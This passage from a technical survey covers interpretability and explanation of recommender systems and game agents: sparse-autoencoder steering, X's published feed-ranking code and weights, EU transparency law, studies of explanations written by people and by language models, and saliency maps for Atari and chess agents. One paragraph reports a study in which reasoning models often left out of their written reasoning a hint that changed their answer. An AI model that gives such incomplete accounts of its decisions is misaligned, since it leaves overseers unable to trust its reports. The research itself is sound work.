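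### Rewriting a vector as a few features

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to search for meaningful directions. The method became popular in work on language models, and researchers have since applied it to reward models as well. Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, use this version on a user's vector x:

$$a=\text{TopK}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(x-b))\bigr),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b$$

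The encoder computes an activation for each of several thousand features. ReLU sets negative activations to zero, and TopK keeps only the K largest. The decoder rebuilds the vector by adding the directions of the active features (the columns of W_dec), each multiplied by its activation. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², plus a term that discourages features that never activate. Other versions replace TopK with a penalty on the sum of the activations.

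There is some reason to expect such features to match concepts. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, imagine that each shopper's purchases come from a few behavioural modes, such as dog owner or home baker. If the user's vector is the average of the vectors of the purchases, then

$$u\approx\sum_k w_k\,d_k$$

where w_k is the share of purchases from mode k and d_k is the average vector of that mode's purchases. Most of the w_k are zero, so this has the same form as the decoder's sum. For neural recommenders that don't simply average, the equation holds only approximately, if at all.

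Accurately reconstructed vectors can still give poor recommendations, because a small error in a vector may reorder the list. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (Arviv, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) therefore also penalises the difference between the original scores and those computed from reconstructed user and item vectors. The reconstructed top-30 lists matched the originals poorly without this penalty, but weighting it too heavily made the features less sparse and less coherent.

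### Naming the features

The autoencoder returns numbered features, and the names come afterwards, from metadata that the recommender never saw.

Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, trained a small transformer to predict the next film in a user's history, then trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on one of its layers. For each genre, they looked for the feature whose activation correlated best with it. The correlation was 0.71 for horror, 0.64 for science fiction and 0.29 for crime, with a mean of 0.44 across genres. The best matches among the layer's own 64 coordinates had a mean correlation of 0.20. This comparison gives the autoencoder an advantage, since the best of 2,048 candidates will tend to beat the best of 64. But the mean correlation hardly changed for autoencoders with more than 256 features, so the number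 of candidates probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Some features matched things that aren't in the genre list, such as Japanese animation, the *Star Wars* series, and films from the 1980s. However, about 102 of the 2,048 features were active at a time on average. That is sparse relative to the number available, but still more than the 64 numbers in the vector they describe.

Arviv and colleagues had GPT-4.5 name each feature based on the items that activated it most. With matrix factorization on MovieLens, the 50 films that most activated the comedy feature were all comedies, but only 52% of the top 50 for the crime feature were crime films. Another feature responded to popularity, and its top ten films were on average among the most-watched 5%. These checks are partly circular because the items used to name a feature are also among those used to check the name.

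In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) used TF-IDF to score each pairing of a feature with a tag written by MovieLens users. The score is high when the two are strongly associated and each is associated with few others. Depending on whether they treated tags or features as the documents, this gave either the feature most unique to a tag or the one most representative of it. Tags such as "Quentin Tarantino" and "James Bond" had highly specific activation patterns, while "boring" did not.

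### Turning down popularity

A recommender that learns from past behaviour tends to favour popular items over the long tail of less popular ones. Ahmadov and Mansoury developed PopSteer to find and adjust the features responsible. They tested it on SASRec, a neural recommender that reads a user's history in order, using film data from MovieLens and music data from Last.fm.

1. Take the most popular items and the least popular items, so that each group accounts for about 20% of all interactions.
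2. Make two synthetic copies of every user. In one, replace each item in the history with a random popular item, and in the other with a random unpopular one.
3. Run both groups through the recommender and the autoencoder, and record each feature's activations.
4. Calculate Cohen's d for each feature j, the difference between its mean activations in the two groups divided by their typical spread:

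$$d_j=\frac{\mu_{j,\text{pop}}-\mu_{j,\text{unpop}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{j,\text{pop}}^2+\sigma_{j,\text{unpop}}^2)/2}}$$

5. For real users, lower the features with positive d and raise those with negative d:

$$a_j'=a_j-\text{sign}(d_j)\,w_j\,\sigma_j,\qquad w_j=\alpha\,\frac{|d_j|-\min|d|}{\max|d|-\min|d|}$$

In an invented example, a feature averages 2.0 for the popular group and 0.8 for the unpopular group, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both, so its d is 2.4. If α is 1.5 and no other feature has a larger d, PopSteer lowers the feature's activation by 1.5 standard deviations for everyone.

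The table shows the results with α set to 1.5 for MovieLens and 4 for Last.fm. The Gini index is 0 when every item appears equally often and approaches 1 when a few items fill all the places. For comparison, Ahmadov and Mansoury also added random noise to the features.

| Data | Adjustment | NDCG@10 | Long-tail coverage | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | none | 0.117 | 0.492 | 0.749 |
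| MovieLens | PopSteer, 1,024 features | 0.117 | 0.507 | 0.747 |
| MovieLens | PopSteer, all 4,096 | 0.111 | 0.624 | 0.668 |
| MovieLens | noise, all 4,096 | 0.111 | 0.549 | 0.739 |
| Last.fm | none | 0.625 | 0.872 | 0.586 |
| Last.fm | PopSteer, 1,024 features | 0.619 | 0.902 | 0.519 |
| Last.fm | PopSteer, all 4,096 | 0.604 | 0.915 | 0.483 |
| Last.fm | noise, all 4,096 | 0.602 | 0.863 | 0.588 |

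Adjusting every feature made exposure more even but lowered NDCG by about 5% on MovieLens and 3% on Last.fm. Adding noise lowered accuracy by about as much and evened out exposure much less. In another test, switching off features with d above 1 lowered the Gini index, and switching off those with d below −1 raised it, as expected from their labels.

Ahmadov and Mansoury define long-tail coverage as the share of recommendations that are unpopular items. By that definition, 87% of the original recommendations on Last.fm were unpopular items, which would leave little bias to correct. The 87% figure may instead be the share of unpopular items that appear in at least one list.

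The improvement also comes from different features in the two datasets. On Last.fm, the 1,024 features with the strongest links to popularity account for almost two-thirds of the fall in the Gini index. On MovieLens they account for almost none of it, and noise on 1,024 features improved exposure more, though it also reduced accuracy more. The largest gain on MovieLens came from adding the 1,024 features with the weakest links, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that popularity bias is concentrated in a few identifiable features.

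Some simpler methods did about as well as PopSteer on MovieLens when the correction was small, including one that divides each item's score by a number that grows with the item's popularity. PopSteer did better with larger corrections, where the other methods kept losing accuracy without making exposure any fairer.

PopSteer may be closer to such methods than it looks. As the formula is written, the change to each activation is the same for every user. Call the list of changes δ. The decoder is linear, and SASRec scores an item by the inner product of its vector q_i with the user's vector, so the new score is

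$$q_i^{\top}(\hat{x}+W_{\text{dec}}\,\delta)=q_i^{\top}\hat{x}+q_i^{\top}W_{\text{dec}}\,\delta$$

The last term doesn't depend on the user, so unless the software does something the formula leaves out, PopSteer gives each item a fixed bonus or penalty. One could probably get a similar correction without an autoencoder by subtracting the popular group's average vector from the unpopular group's and adding some of the difference to every user's vector. The paper doesn't compare PopSteer with this simpler method.

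### Dials for genres, tags and audiences

Klenitskiy and colleagues steered the recommender by fixing one feature at a chosen value and passing the layer's reconstructed activations to the rest of the network. One user's recommendations were mostly action films and thrillers. Setting the science fiction feature to 2 added several science fiction films, and setting it to 5, higher than most real activations, filled the list with them. Many of these were also action films or thrillers, so the list still reflected the user's other tastes. Across all test users, increasing each of five genre features steadily raised that genre's share of the list. In most cases, settings between −2 and 2 reduced NDCG by less than 10%, while settings beyond 5 could reduce it much more.

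Spišák and colleagues want users and editors to have a panel of such dials. (Some controls over recommendations are a legal requirement for large platforms, but these would be voluntary.) They placed an autoencoder inside two recommenders, the linear model ELSA and the neural model MultVAE. To steer towards feature j, they mixed it into the user's activations z, scaled to add up to 1:

$$\tilde{z}=(1-\alpha)\,\bar{z}+\alpha\,e_j$$

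Here e_j has a 1 for feature j and zeros elsewhere. For a user who liked classic Hollywood films and musicals, raising the "love story" feature with α = 0.15 promoted *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music* as well as *Titanic*.

To measure this over many users, they steered each user's recommendations towards the tag that stood out most in that user's films hidden from the recommender. In ELSA, mild steering brought in more films with that tag and kept the recommendations relevant. The design makes relevance easier to keep, because the hidden films both determine the tag and serve as the correct answers. In MultVAE, steering by the most representative features failed completely, because many tags shared the same features. Steering by the most unique features worked somewhat better, but still less well than in ELSA. MultVAE's features had been the most selective by one of the paper's measures,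 so features that appear selective don't necessarily work well for steering.

Arviv and colleagues changed an item instead of a user. In a matrix factorization model trained on Last.fm data, they raised a genre feature in Bob Dylan's vector until he appeared in the top 30 recommendations for people who mainly listen to metal, electronic music or contemporary pop.

In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) found that scaling features had only a tiny effect on recommendations. They trained a Matryoshka autoencoder on matrix factorization vectors for Amazon fashion products. In this kind of autoencoder, the first few features must give a usable reconstruction on their own, and later ones add detail. Claude Opus 4.5 named the 50 features, six of which related to women's clothing. Multiplying these six by 1.5 raised the share of women's products from 53%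 to 54% for a sample of 50 users, and halving them lowered it to 52%. Each change amounts to half a product in a list of 50. The effect may have been small partly because the autoencoder had learned only from item vectors, while the experiment changed user vectors.

Alfasi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the six features form a controllable axis with a causal effect on recommendations. They don't report the effect of changing six other features by the same factor, so a shift this small could have nothing to do with women's clothing.

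### From steering to understanding

Even if turning up a sparse autoencoder feature labelled "science fiction" reliably makes a recommender suggest more science fiction, this does not by itself show that its ordinary recommendations depend on that concept.

But steering would work in many recommenders even if that weren't true. Films with the same audience have similar vectors, so moving a user's vector towards science fiction films raises those films' inner products with the user's vector, and therefore their scores. The recommender might only have learned that these films share an audience. The same arithmetic moves Bob Dylan into the metal fans' lists, and this doesn't show how the model represented him before the change.

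In the terms used for activation patching, turning a feature up tests whether it is sufficient to produce an effect, and switching it off tests whether it is necessary for ordinary recommendations. Klenitskiy and colleagues switched off the science fiction feature for a user whose recommendations were all science fiction. Setting it to 0 removed only some of those films. Removing the rest required setting it to −2, which never occurs naturally because activations can't be negative. At least for this user, other features must also have supported the science fiction films.

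PopSteer's switch-off test is stronger evidence, since it covers whole datasets and works in both directions. It shows that the recommender's output depends on those features, but not that they represent popularity. The popular and unpopular films in MovieLens surely differ in other ways, such as genre, age and language, and any feature that responds to one of these could get a high d.

Controls can rule out some other explanations. The table lists the ones in each paper's main experiments.

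| Study | Random comparison | Simpler directions | Retrained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadov and Mansoury | noise added to features | none | none |
| Klenitskiy and colleagues | none | linear probe for each genre | five runs, for correlations with genres |
| Spišák and colleagues | none | none | many settings, for reconstruction |
| Arviv and colleagues | none | none | different loss weights, for fidelity and coherence |
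| Alfasi and colleagues | none | none | one plain autoencoder, for ranking quality |
| Kozaczuk and colleagues (no steering) | random projections; nearly frozen random decoder | PCA, ICA and K-means | five on shopping data, two on MovieLens |

Noise is a weak control for PopSteer because it is drawn separately for each user and so pushes users in different directions, while PopSteer pushes everyone the same way. A fixed shift of equal size with random signs would be a fairer comparison. A random control is less important for the genre steering, because each of the five features raised its own genre, which random directions would be unlikely to do.

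The linear probe is the most informative steering control. Klenitskiy and colleagues trained a probe to recognise each genre from the recommender's activations, then steered along the direction it found. The probes' mean correlation with the genres was 0.7, much higher than that of the autoencoder's features, but they steered about as well as the features did. The features did better for westerns and worse for children's films. Steering about as well as the probes is a good result for a method that learns without genre labels. But if a direction chosen only for its correlation with a genre works about as well, successful steering can't show that the autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

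Kozaczuk and colleagues avoided this difficulty by testing on data where they knew the right answer. They defined 75 behavioural modes and had Claude Sonnet 4 write purchase histories for 100,000 imaginary shoppers, each with two to six modes. They then trained SASRec on these histories and checked whether an autoencoder's features matched the modes. The autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 modes (97%), compared with 59% for independent component analysis (ICA) and 52% for K-means clustering. But one mode was often spread over several features, so the typical single feature had a correlation of only 0.28 with its mode. Merging similar features raised this to 0.54, still below ICA's 0.62.

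The experiments included an autoencoder with a nearly frozen random decoder because other researchers had reported in 2026 that such autoencoders could match fully trained ones on language models. On averaged product vectors, it performed about as well as the trained autoencoder only when the vectors had few dimensions. This is evidence that training matters, although the synthetic shoppers behave as the method assumes.

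Real shoppers' modes are unknown, so Kozaczuk and colleagues had a language model name the features, then used the names to find people who had recently become parents or moved home. Averaged over the two tasks, the autoencoder's top-ranked users included 5.3 times as many such people as expected by chance, compared with 4.8 times for ICA. They repeated the naming on one of the five trained autoencoders, using Llama 3.3 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. That autoencoder's lead over ICA on these tasks shrank from 0.32 to about 0.03, so much of its advantage depended on which model named the features.

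## What a social media feed tells its users: X's For You timeline

The experiments with autoencoders required full access to the recommender, but people who use a social network know only what the company shows them. X, formerly Twitter, published parts of the code behind its main feed, the For You timeline, in 2023 and again in January, May and August 2026. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) describes X as the only major social network to have done so. A user who finds an angry post from a stranger at the top of the feed might hope to learn from this code why it is there.

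### From thousands of posts to thirty-five

X builds the feed in stages. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023) quotes the company's own outline: fetch candidates from several sources, rank them with a machine learning model, then apply filters, for example to remove posts from blocked accounts. The 2026 system keeps roughly this layout. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer read the August code with the help of AI, traces one request:

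1. Retrieval collects a few thousand candidates. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, compares learned vectors for the user and for posts to find promising posts by strangers.
2. A ranking model, also called Phoenix, predicts how likely the user is to take each of about sixty actions on each post, such as liking it or reporting it. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results.
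3. Several adjustments change these scores, and the system keeps 50 posts.
4. Visibility checks remove some of the 50, and up to 35 appear in the feed. Posts from strangers face 26 checks that posts from followed accounts don't.

Phoenix scores each post independently of the other candidates, so a pointwise explanation would suit its score. The adjustments then make a post's final score depend on the other candidates too. To stop one person from filling the feed, the system multiplies the score of an author's next post by 0.625, the one after that by about 0.44, and so on down to a minimum of 0.25. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75.

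Suppose a friend has written three posts, and the ranking model gives the lowest-scoring one 0.40. It gives a stranger's post 0.25. The adjustments reduce the friend's score to 0.40 × 0.4375 = 0.175 and the stranger's to 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.188, so the stranger's post ranks higher. Even a faithful explanation of the model's predictions would give the wrong reason for this order.

A post that retrieval never fetched has no score, so nothing in the ranking model can explain its absence. A rule for new posts by small accounts can also lift one of them to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, even though its model score would put it lower.

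Users can't easily find out by experiment either. Deleting a past action, as in the counterfactual explanations of recommenders, could change both which posts the system retrieves and how it scores them. JOPR notes that for three minutes after a request, a refresh can reuse the earlier scores. Someone who likes a few gardening posts and immediately refreshes may therefore be looking at old results.

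### One post's score

The ranker that Twitter published in 2023 predicted 15 kinds of engagement. *Engagement Weight Calculator* describes the same rule of multiplying and adding that X still uses. For user u and post p,

$$\text{score}(u,p)=\sum_a w_a\,P(a\mid u,p)$$

where a ranges over the actions, P is the predicted probability that the user takes the action, and w_a is its weight. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Social Media Today gives 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with, and *X just open sourced its algorithm* gives about −369 for a report. The table applies these weights to invented probabilities. It also applies the August 2026 weights from Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026).

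| Predicted action | Probability | 2023 weight | Contribution | 2026 weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| Repost | 0.02 | 1 | 0.020 | 1 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 0.01 | 13.5 | 0.135 | 5 | 0.050 |
| Reply, then author engages | 0.002 | 75 | 0.150 | not listed | |
| Report | 0.0005 | −369 | −0.185 | −234 | −0.117 |
| Total | | | 0.17 | | 0.003 |

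With the 2023 weights, the chance of a reply adds almost three times as much to the post's score as the chance of a like, although a like is ten times as probable. A one-in-2,000 chance of a report cancels more than half of the score from all other actions. With the 2026 weights, the same post scores almost zero, though the newer model would predict different probabilities and count many more actions.

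Because the score is a sum, the table shows exactly how much each predicted action contributes to it. It doesn't explain the predictions themselves. To explain why the neural network predicts a 1% probability that this user will reply, one would need SHAP, a probe or some other method.

The published weights are also easy to misread. JOPR points out that they multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of what other people have done, and that a long comment in the code now explains this. After the August release, people had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. According to Foreground Digital, another comment explains that the weights reflect how often people take an action as well as how much X values it. Copying a post's link has a weight of 20 partly because hardly anyone does it, so the weights aren't a direct measure of X's priorities. Sources also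 disagree on the weight for following the author, which is 4 according to Foreground Digital and 8 according to BusinessToday's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*.

### What X has published and what it hasn't

The 2023 release contained a lot of code but lacked most of what determines a ranking. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP at New York University, reports that key parameters, feature sets, trained model weights and data were absent or abstracted. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm what does it tell us* argues that the data matters much more than the code. Two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm.

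This applies even more to the 2026 system. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the guide to the new code, describes a transformer adapted from Grok-1, a language model xAI had released earlier. Its developers claim to have removed every hand-engineered feature. The old ranker had hundreds, which an explanation could at least have named. A comment in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that a political slant no longer has to appear in the code. A model that learns from likes and replies may learn to favour anger without any programmer writing a rule for it.

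John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the January version was "redacted" and gave only a pretence of transparency. The May 15 version added a pipeline that outsiders could run, but X did not release the action weights until August. That release was 10 to 15 times larger, as Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. It also included the filters and the model's configuration. X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers could use them to avoid detection. An anonymous guide to the repository, *What's missing*, also lists as missing the trained parameters of the live Phoenix model, the method X uses to compile a user's history of actions, and several cut-off values that X had blanked out.

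Without the live parameters, an outsider can do the arithmetic in the table above but can't obtain the real probabilities. This is a serious gap because nearly all of the feed's personalization comes from those probabilities.

Publishing code also doesn't prove that X runs it. In July, TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches the public code. Before the August release, researchers with early access trained and ran the Phoenix scoring system independently, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). That is useful evidence that the code works, but not that it matches the live system.

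The settings also change quickly. Mick, who tracks the releases with Claude's help, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for marking a post "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −55.72 in a later release. The weight for a like went from 0.5 to 0.708. In the later release, X also described labels for posts that push people to reply. Posts with these labels get no points for predicted replies. One switch that controls this rule isn't in the public code, so Mick could only guess that the rule was active. Musk also announced new models that favour posts people spend time on and read to the end, but X hasn't disclosed how much influence they have, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

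Along with the August code, X began testing a page called Under the Hood. The pilot is open only to a random selection of accounts at least a year old. Users who posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file of any labels on their account or posts that may limit their visibility. Keith Coleman, X's head of product, wrote that the public should be able to answer the question "Why am I seeing this post?" The page helps authors find out why others may not be seeing their posts, but it doesn't answer Coleman's question for readers.

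### What European law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a regulation adopted in 2022, requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. Platforms must include the criteria that matter most in choosing what to suggest, the reasons for the parameters' relative importance, and any options users have to change those parameters. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the interface that shows the ordered content.

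Under Article 38, very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X) must also give each of their recommenders at least one option that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's interests or behaviour.

A table of action weights covers part of what Article 27 requires, but the article also requires plain language in the terms and conditions, which a code repository doesn't provide. Because the terms are the same for everybody, a platform can describe its main parameters well without explaining why a particular post reached a particular user.

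The alternative under Article 38 is often a chronological feed. KGI's *Better Feeds Algorithms That Put People First* (2025), a report by an expert group on recommender systems, calls the choice between today's default feeds and chronological or non-personalised ones a false choice. The group wants platforms to optimise for long-term value to users instead of short-term engagement. Dials for individual concepts, like those Spišák and colleagues tested, would also give people more than two options.

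The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023. In January 2025 it ordered the company to hand over internal documents about its recommender and preserve documents about future changes to it. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but the fine concerned X's blue checkmarks, advertising archive and restrictions on researchers' access to data, not its recommender. In January 2026 it extended the proceedings to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of its recommender, including the risks of switching to a Grok-based system. The extension concerns the feed's effects on society, which a company could fail to control even if it described the feed's parameters clearly.

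### Measuring effects without the mechanism

Researchers can measure some of these effects without seeing any code. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied Twitter in February 2023, shortly before the first code release. They recruited 806 users to install a browser extension, which collected about ten tweets from the top of each person's personalised timeline and about ten that a chronological one would have shown at the same moment. The participants then answered questions about each tweet, including whether its author was expressing anger and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

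Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological timeline, and 46% expressed hostility towards a political out-group, compared with 38%. Readers reported feeling worse about the out-group after reading the tweets the algorithm selected. They also didn't prefer its selection of political tweets, which counts against the claim that the feed gives people what they want.

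The audit compared both timelines for the same person at the same moment, so differences between users or between news days can't explain the result. But the personalised timeline included posts from strangers, while the chronological one contained only followed accounts, so the extra anger could have come from retrieval, ranking or both. The heavy weight on replies is a plausible cause, since people like to argue with posts that make them angry. The audit didn't test this, and X has since replaced the ranker.

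Milli and colleagues also reordered the collected tweets by what the participants said they wanted to see, instead of by engagement. This reduced anger and hostility but tended to favour tweets from the reader's own political side.

Longer exposure to a feed can have effects that a single snapshot doesn't show. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted some of users' political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching. If so, choosing the option that Article 38 guarantees may not undo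 the effects on people who have already spent months on the default feed.

### Reasons that persuade without informing

A platform could instead show a short reason next to each post. Whether this would help depends on how the reason affects the reader, which researchers have studied in film and book recommenders since long before modern feeds.

In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000), Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl showed 78 users of the film recommendation site MovieLens a series of hypothetical recommendations, each with one of 21 explanations. The users rated how likely they would be to see each film on a scale from 1 to 7. A simple bar chart of how similar users had rated the film, with good and bad ratings grouped together, scored highest, averaging 5.25. Recommendations with no extra information averaged about 4.5. A more detailed graph of the same kind of data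 averaged 4.36, so users were less interested when they saw more of the computation.

The second-ranked explanation, which scored 5.19, was that MovieLens had predicted the user's ratings correctly 80% of the time in the past. That may be a good reason to trust the system in general, but it doesn't explain why the system picked this film. The experiment measured how well an explanation persuades users to watch a film, and evidently an explanation can do that very well without giving any reason for the choice.

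In *Explaining Recommendations*, Bilgic and Mooney (2005) distinguished explanations that sell an item from explanations that inform users about it. Their system, LIBRA, recommended books to 34 people and hid the title and author. Participants rated each book from 1 to 5 using only an explanation, then rated it again after reading its pages on Amazon. On this view, a good explanation should lead people to the same rating they give once they know more about the book.

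The bar chart of similar users' ratings, which had done best on MovieLens, led people to overrate books by about three-quarters of a point on average, and the ratings they gave with the chart had almost no correlation with their later ratings. A list of keywords from the book that matched the user's tastes caused no overrating on average, and the correlation with later ratings was 0.34. A list of the user's own past ratings that had most influenced the recommendation was also accurate on average, with a correlation of 0.23.

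These are small numbers from a small study, and reading about a book on Amazon isn't the same as reading the book. The design is still much better than asking people which explanation they like. But as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, an explanation can help people judge correctly without being faithful. It would be worth testing whether a feed's explanations help users judge correctly and whether they are faithful.

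### Explanations written by language models

Language models make the problem worse because they can write a fluent, personal reason for any recommendation. Research on this use is still fairly thin. In *On Explaining Recommendations with Large Language Models*, Said (2025) searched computing literature from the two years after ChatGPT's launch and found 232 articles, only six of which dealt directly with using such models to explain recommendations.

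Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, tested six systems that generate written explanations for recommendations, using Amazon reviews from five product categories. They used a language model to break the reviews into single statements, then checked how many statements in the generated explanations agreed with those from the reviews. The explanations scored high on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, between 0.81 and 0.90 out of 1, but in the check by a language model, the reviews supported only 4% to 33% of the explanations' statements.

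An explanation can also be true without giving the reason a post was shown. Suppose a post about tomatoes from a small account appears in sixteenth place in someone's For You feed. A language model given the post and the user's history would probably write that the post matches the user's interest in gardening. That may be true, and the user may find it helpful, but the post might be there because of the rule that gives small accounts a chance. To explain the placement correctly, the language model would need a record of the post's path through the pipeline: which source fetched it, what the ranker predicted, and which adjustments and filters applied.

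Phoenix can't supply the explanation itself, because although its architecture is adapted from a language model, it outputs probabilities rather than text. Even a model that does write about its own decisions may leave out what decided them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints to the answers in multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in only 39%.

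## Saliency maps for game-playing agents, and tests of what they show

Researchers who train an agent to play a video game can stop the game at any frame, change something and see how the agent responds, whereas outsiders can't rerun X's feed with one post changed. Much of the work on explaining agents uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The agent takes the screen as input and outputs a joystick action, which is similar enough to image classification that saliency maps became the usual explanation.

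### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found that maps made from derivatives were hard to read for these agents. A derivative can respond to changes that no real screen would contain. They proposed removing a little information instead:

1. Blur a small patch of the current frame and leave the rest sharp.
2. Run the agent on the altered frame and measure how much its output changes.
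3. Repeat for patches all over the screen, and colour each one by the size of the change.

For a patch centred on pixel (i, j) of frame I_t, the altered frame is

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j)=I_t\odot(1-M_{ij})+A(I_t)\odot M_{ij}$$

Here A(I_t) is a blurred copy of the frame, M_ij is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades with distance, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Blurring the ball in Pong only makes the agent less certain where the ball is. Covering the patch with a grey square would be simpler, but the square's edges would add something new to the screen.

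The agents have two outputs. The actor gives each action a probability, and the critic estimates the state value. Each output gets its own map:

$$S_\pi=\tfrac12\,\lVert u(I_{1:t})-u(I'_{1:t})\rVert^2,\qquad S_V=\tfrac12\,\bigl(V(I_{1:t})-V(I'_{1:t})\bigr)^2$$

I_{1:t} is the sequence of frames so far, and I′_{1:t} is the same sequence with the latest frame altered. The vector u contains the actor's logits, one for each action. For an 80 × 80 pixel frame with a patch every five pixels, each map takes 256 altered frames.

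To test the method, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert agent, using frames with a few extra pixels at the top. These pixels encoded the expert's most likely action for some agents and were random for the control agents. Both kinds of agent matched or beat human scores on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games.

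They also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout. The share who thought the control agent had the more robust strategy was 36% without saliency maps and 58% with them.

The hint test shows that the method can find a feature the agent depends on, but it was an easy case. These agents learned by copying the right answer for each frame, much as a classifier does, and the hint pixels revealed that answer. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) points out that this was the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified a map, and that they had inserted the feature themselves.

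### Why an agent's map is harder to read

Saliency maps of an agent's policy and its value estimate can highlight different things in the same frame. In one frame of Space Invaders, the policy map highlights the alien the agent is about to shoot, while the value map still highlights an alien it has just destroyed. Someone who sees only one map could easily misunderstand what the agent is doing.

A patch can also affect every action's logit equally. Suppose the logits for three actions are 2, 1 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If blurring a patch raises the logits to 5, 4 and 3, the probabilities and the agent's behavior don't change, but S_π still gives the patch a saliency of 13.5.

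Finally, the method blurs only the latest frame, although the agents also have a memory of earlier ones. In Pong, the map showed that an agent preparing a winning shot responded mostly to its own paddle and hardly at all to the ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability and had overfitted to its opponent. But the agent could also have remembered the ball's position and speed from earlier frames, in which case blurring it in the latest frame might have little effect.

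They did try to measure the role of memory by shrinking the agent's memory vector by 1% and recording how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They call this result preliminary because the policy might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

### Isolating the chosen action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces SARFA, a method for explaining one chosen action. In chess, the features are squares and the perturbation removes a piece. In the paper's example, the engine Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6, trapping Black's rook and queen. The trap depends on another bishop, which a white knight protects.

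A 2018 method by Iyer and colleagues measures how much the chosen move's action value falls when a piece is removed. It marks White's queen as important, even though the queen has no part in the trap, because removing it makes all of White's moves worse. The method of Greydanus and colleagues counts changes to every move, so it marks a black pawn on c6 whose removal makes another bishop move better but leaves the value of the chosen one unchanged.

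SARFA first turns the action values into shares. For the chosen action â in state s,

$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}},\qquad \Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$$

where s′ is the state after the perturbation. If all the action values change by the same amount, Δp is zero. SARFA then computes shares among the other actions only, and measures how far the perturbation changes them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero for identical distributions. The saliency is the harmonic mean of Δp and K:

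$$K=\frac{1}{1+D},\qquad S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

A harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so a piece scores highly only if removing it makes the chosen move less attractive without much changing how the other moves compare with each other. The next table shows the three methods applied to invented action values, with the chosen move listed first.

| Piece removed | Action values | Greydanus and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues | Δp | K | SARFA |
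|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3, 2, −2 | | | | | |
| queen | 0, −1, −5 | 13.5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| knight | 1, 2, −2 | 2 | 2 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.63 |
| pawn | 3, 2, 3 | 12.5 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Only SARFA ranks the knight first. It still gives the pawn about half the knight's score, so the formula reduces the importance assigned to such pieces but doesn't eliminate it.

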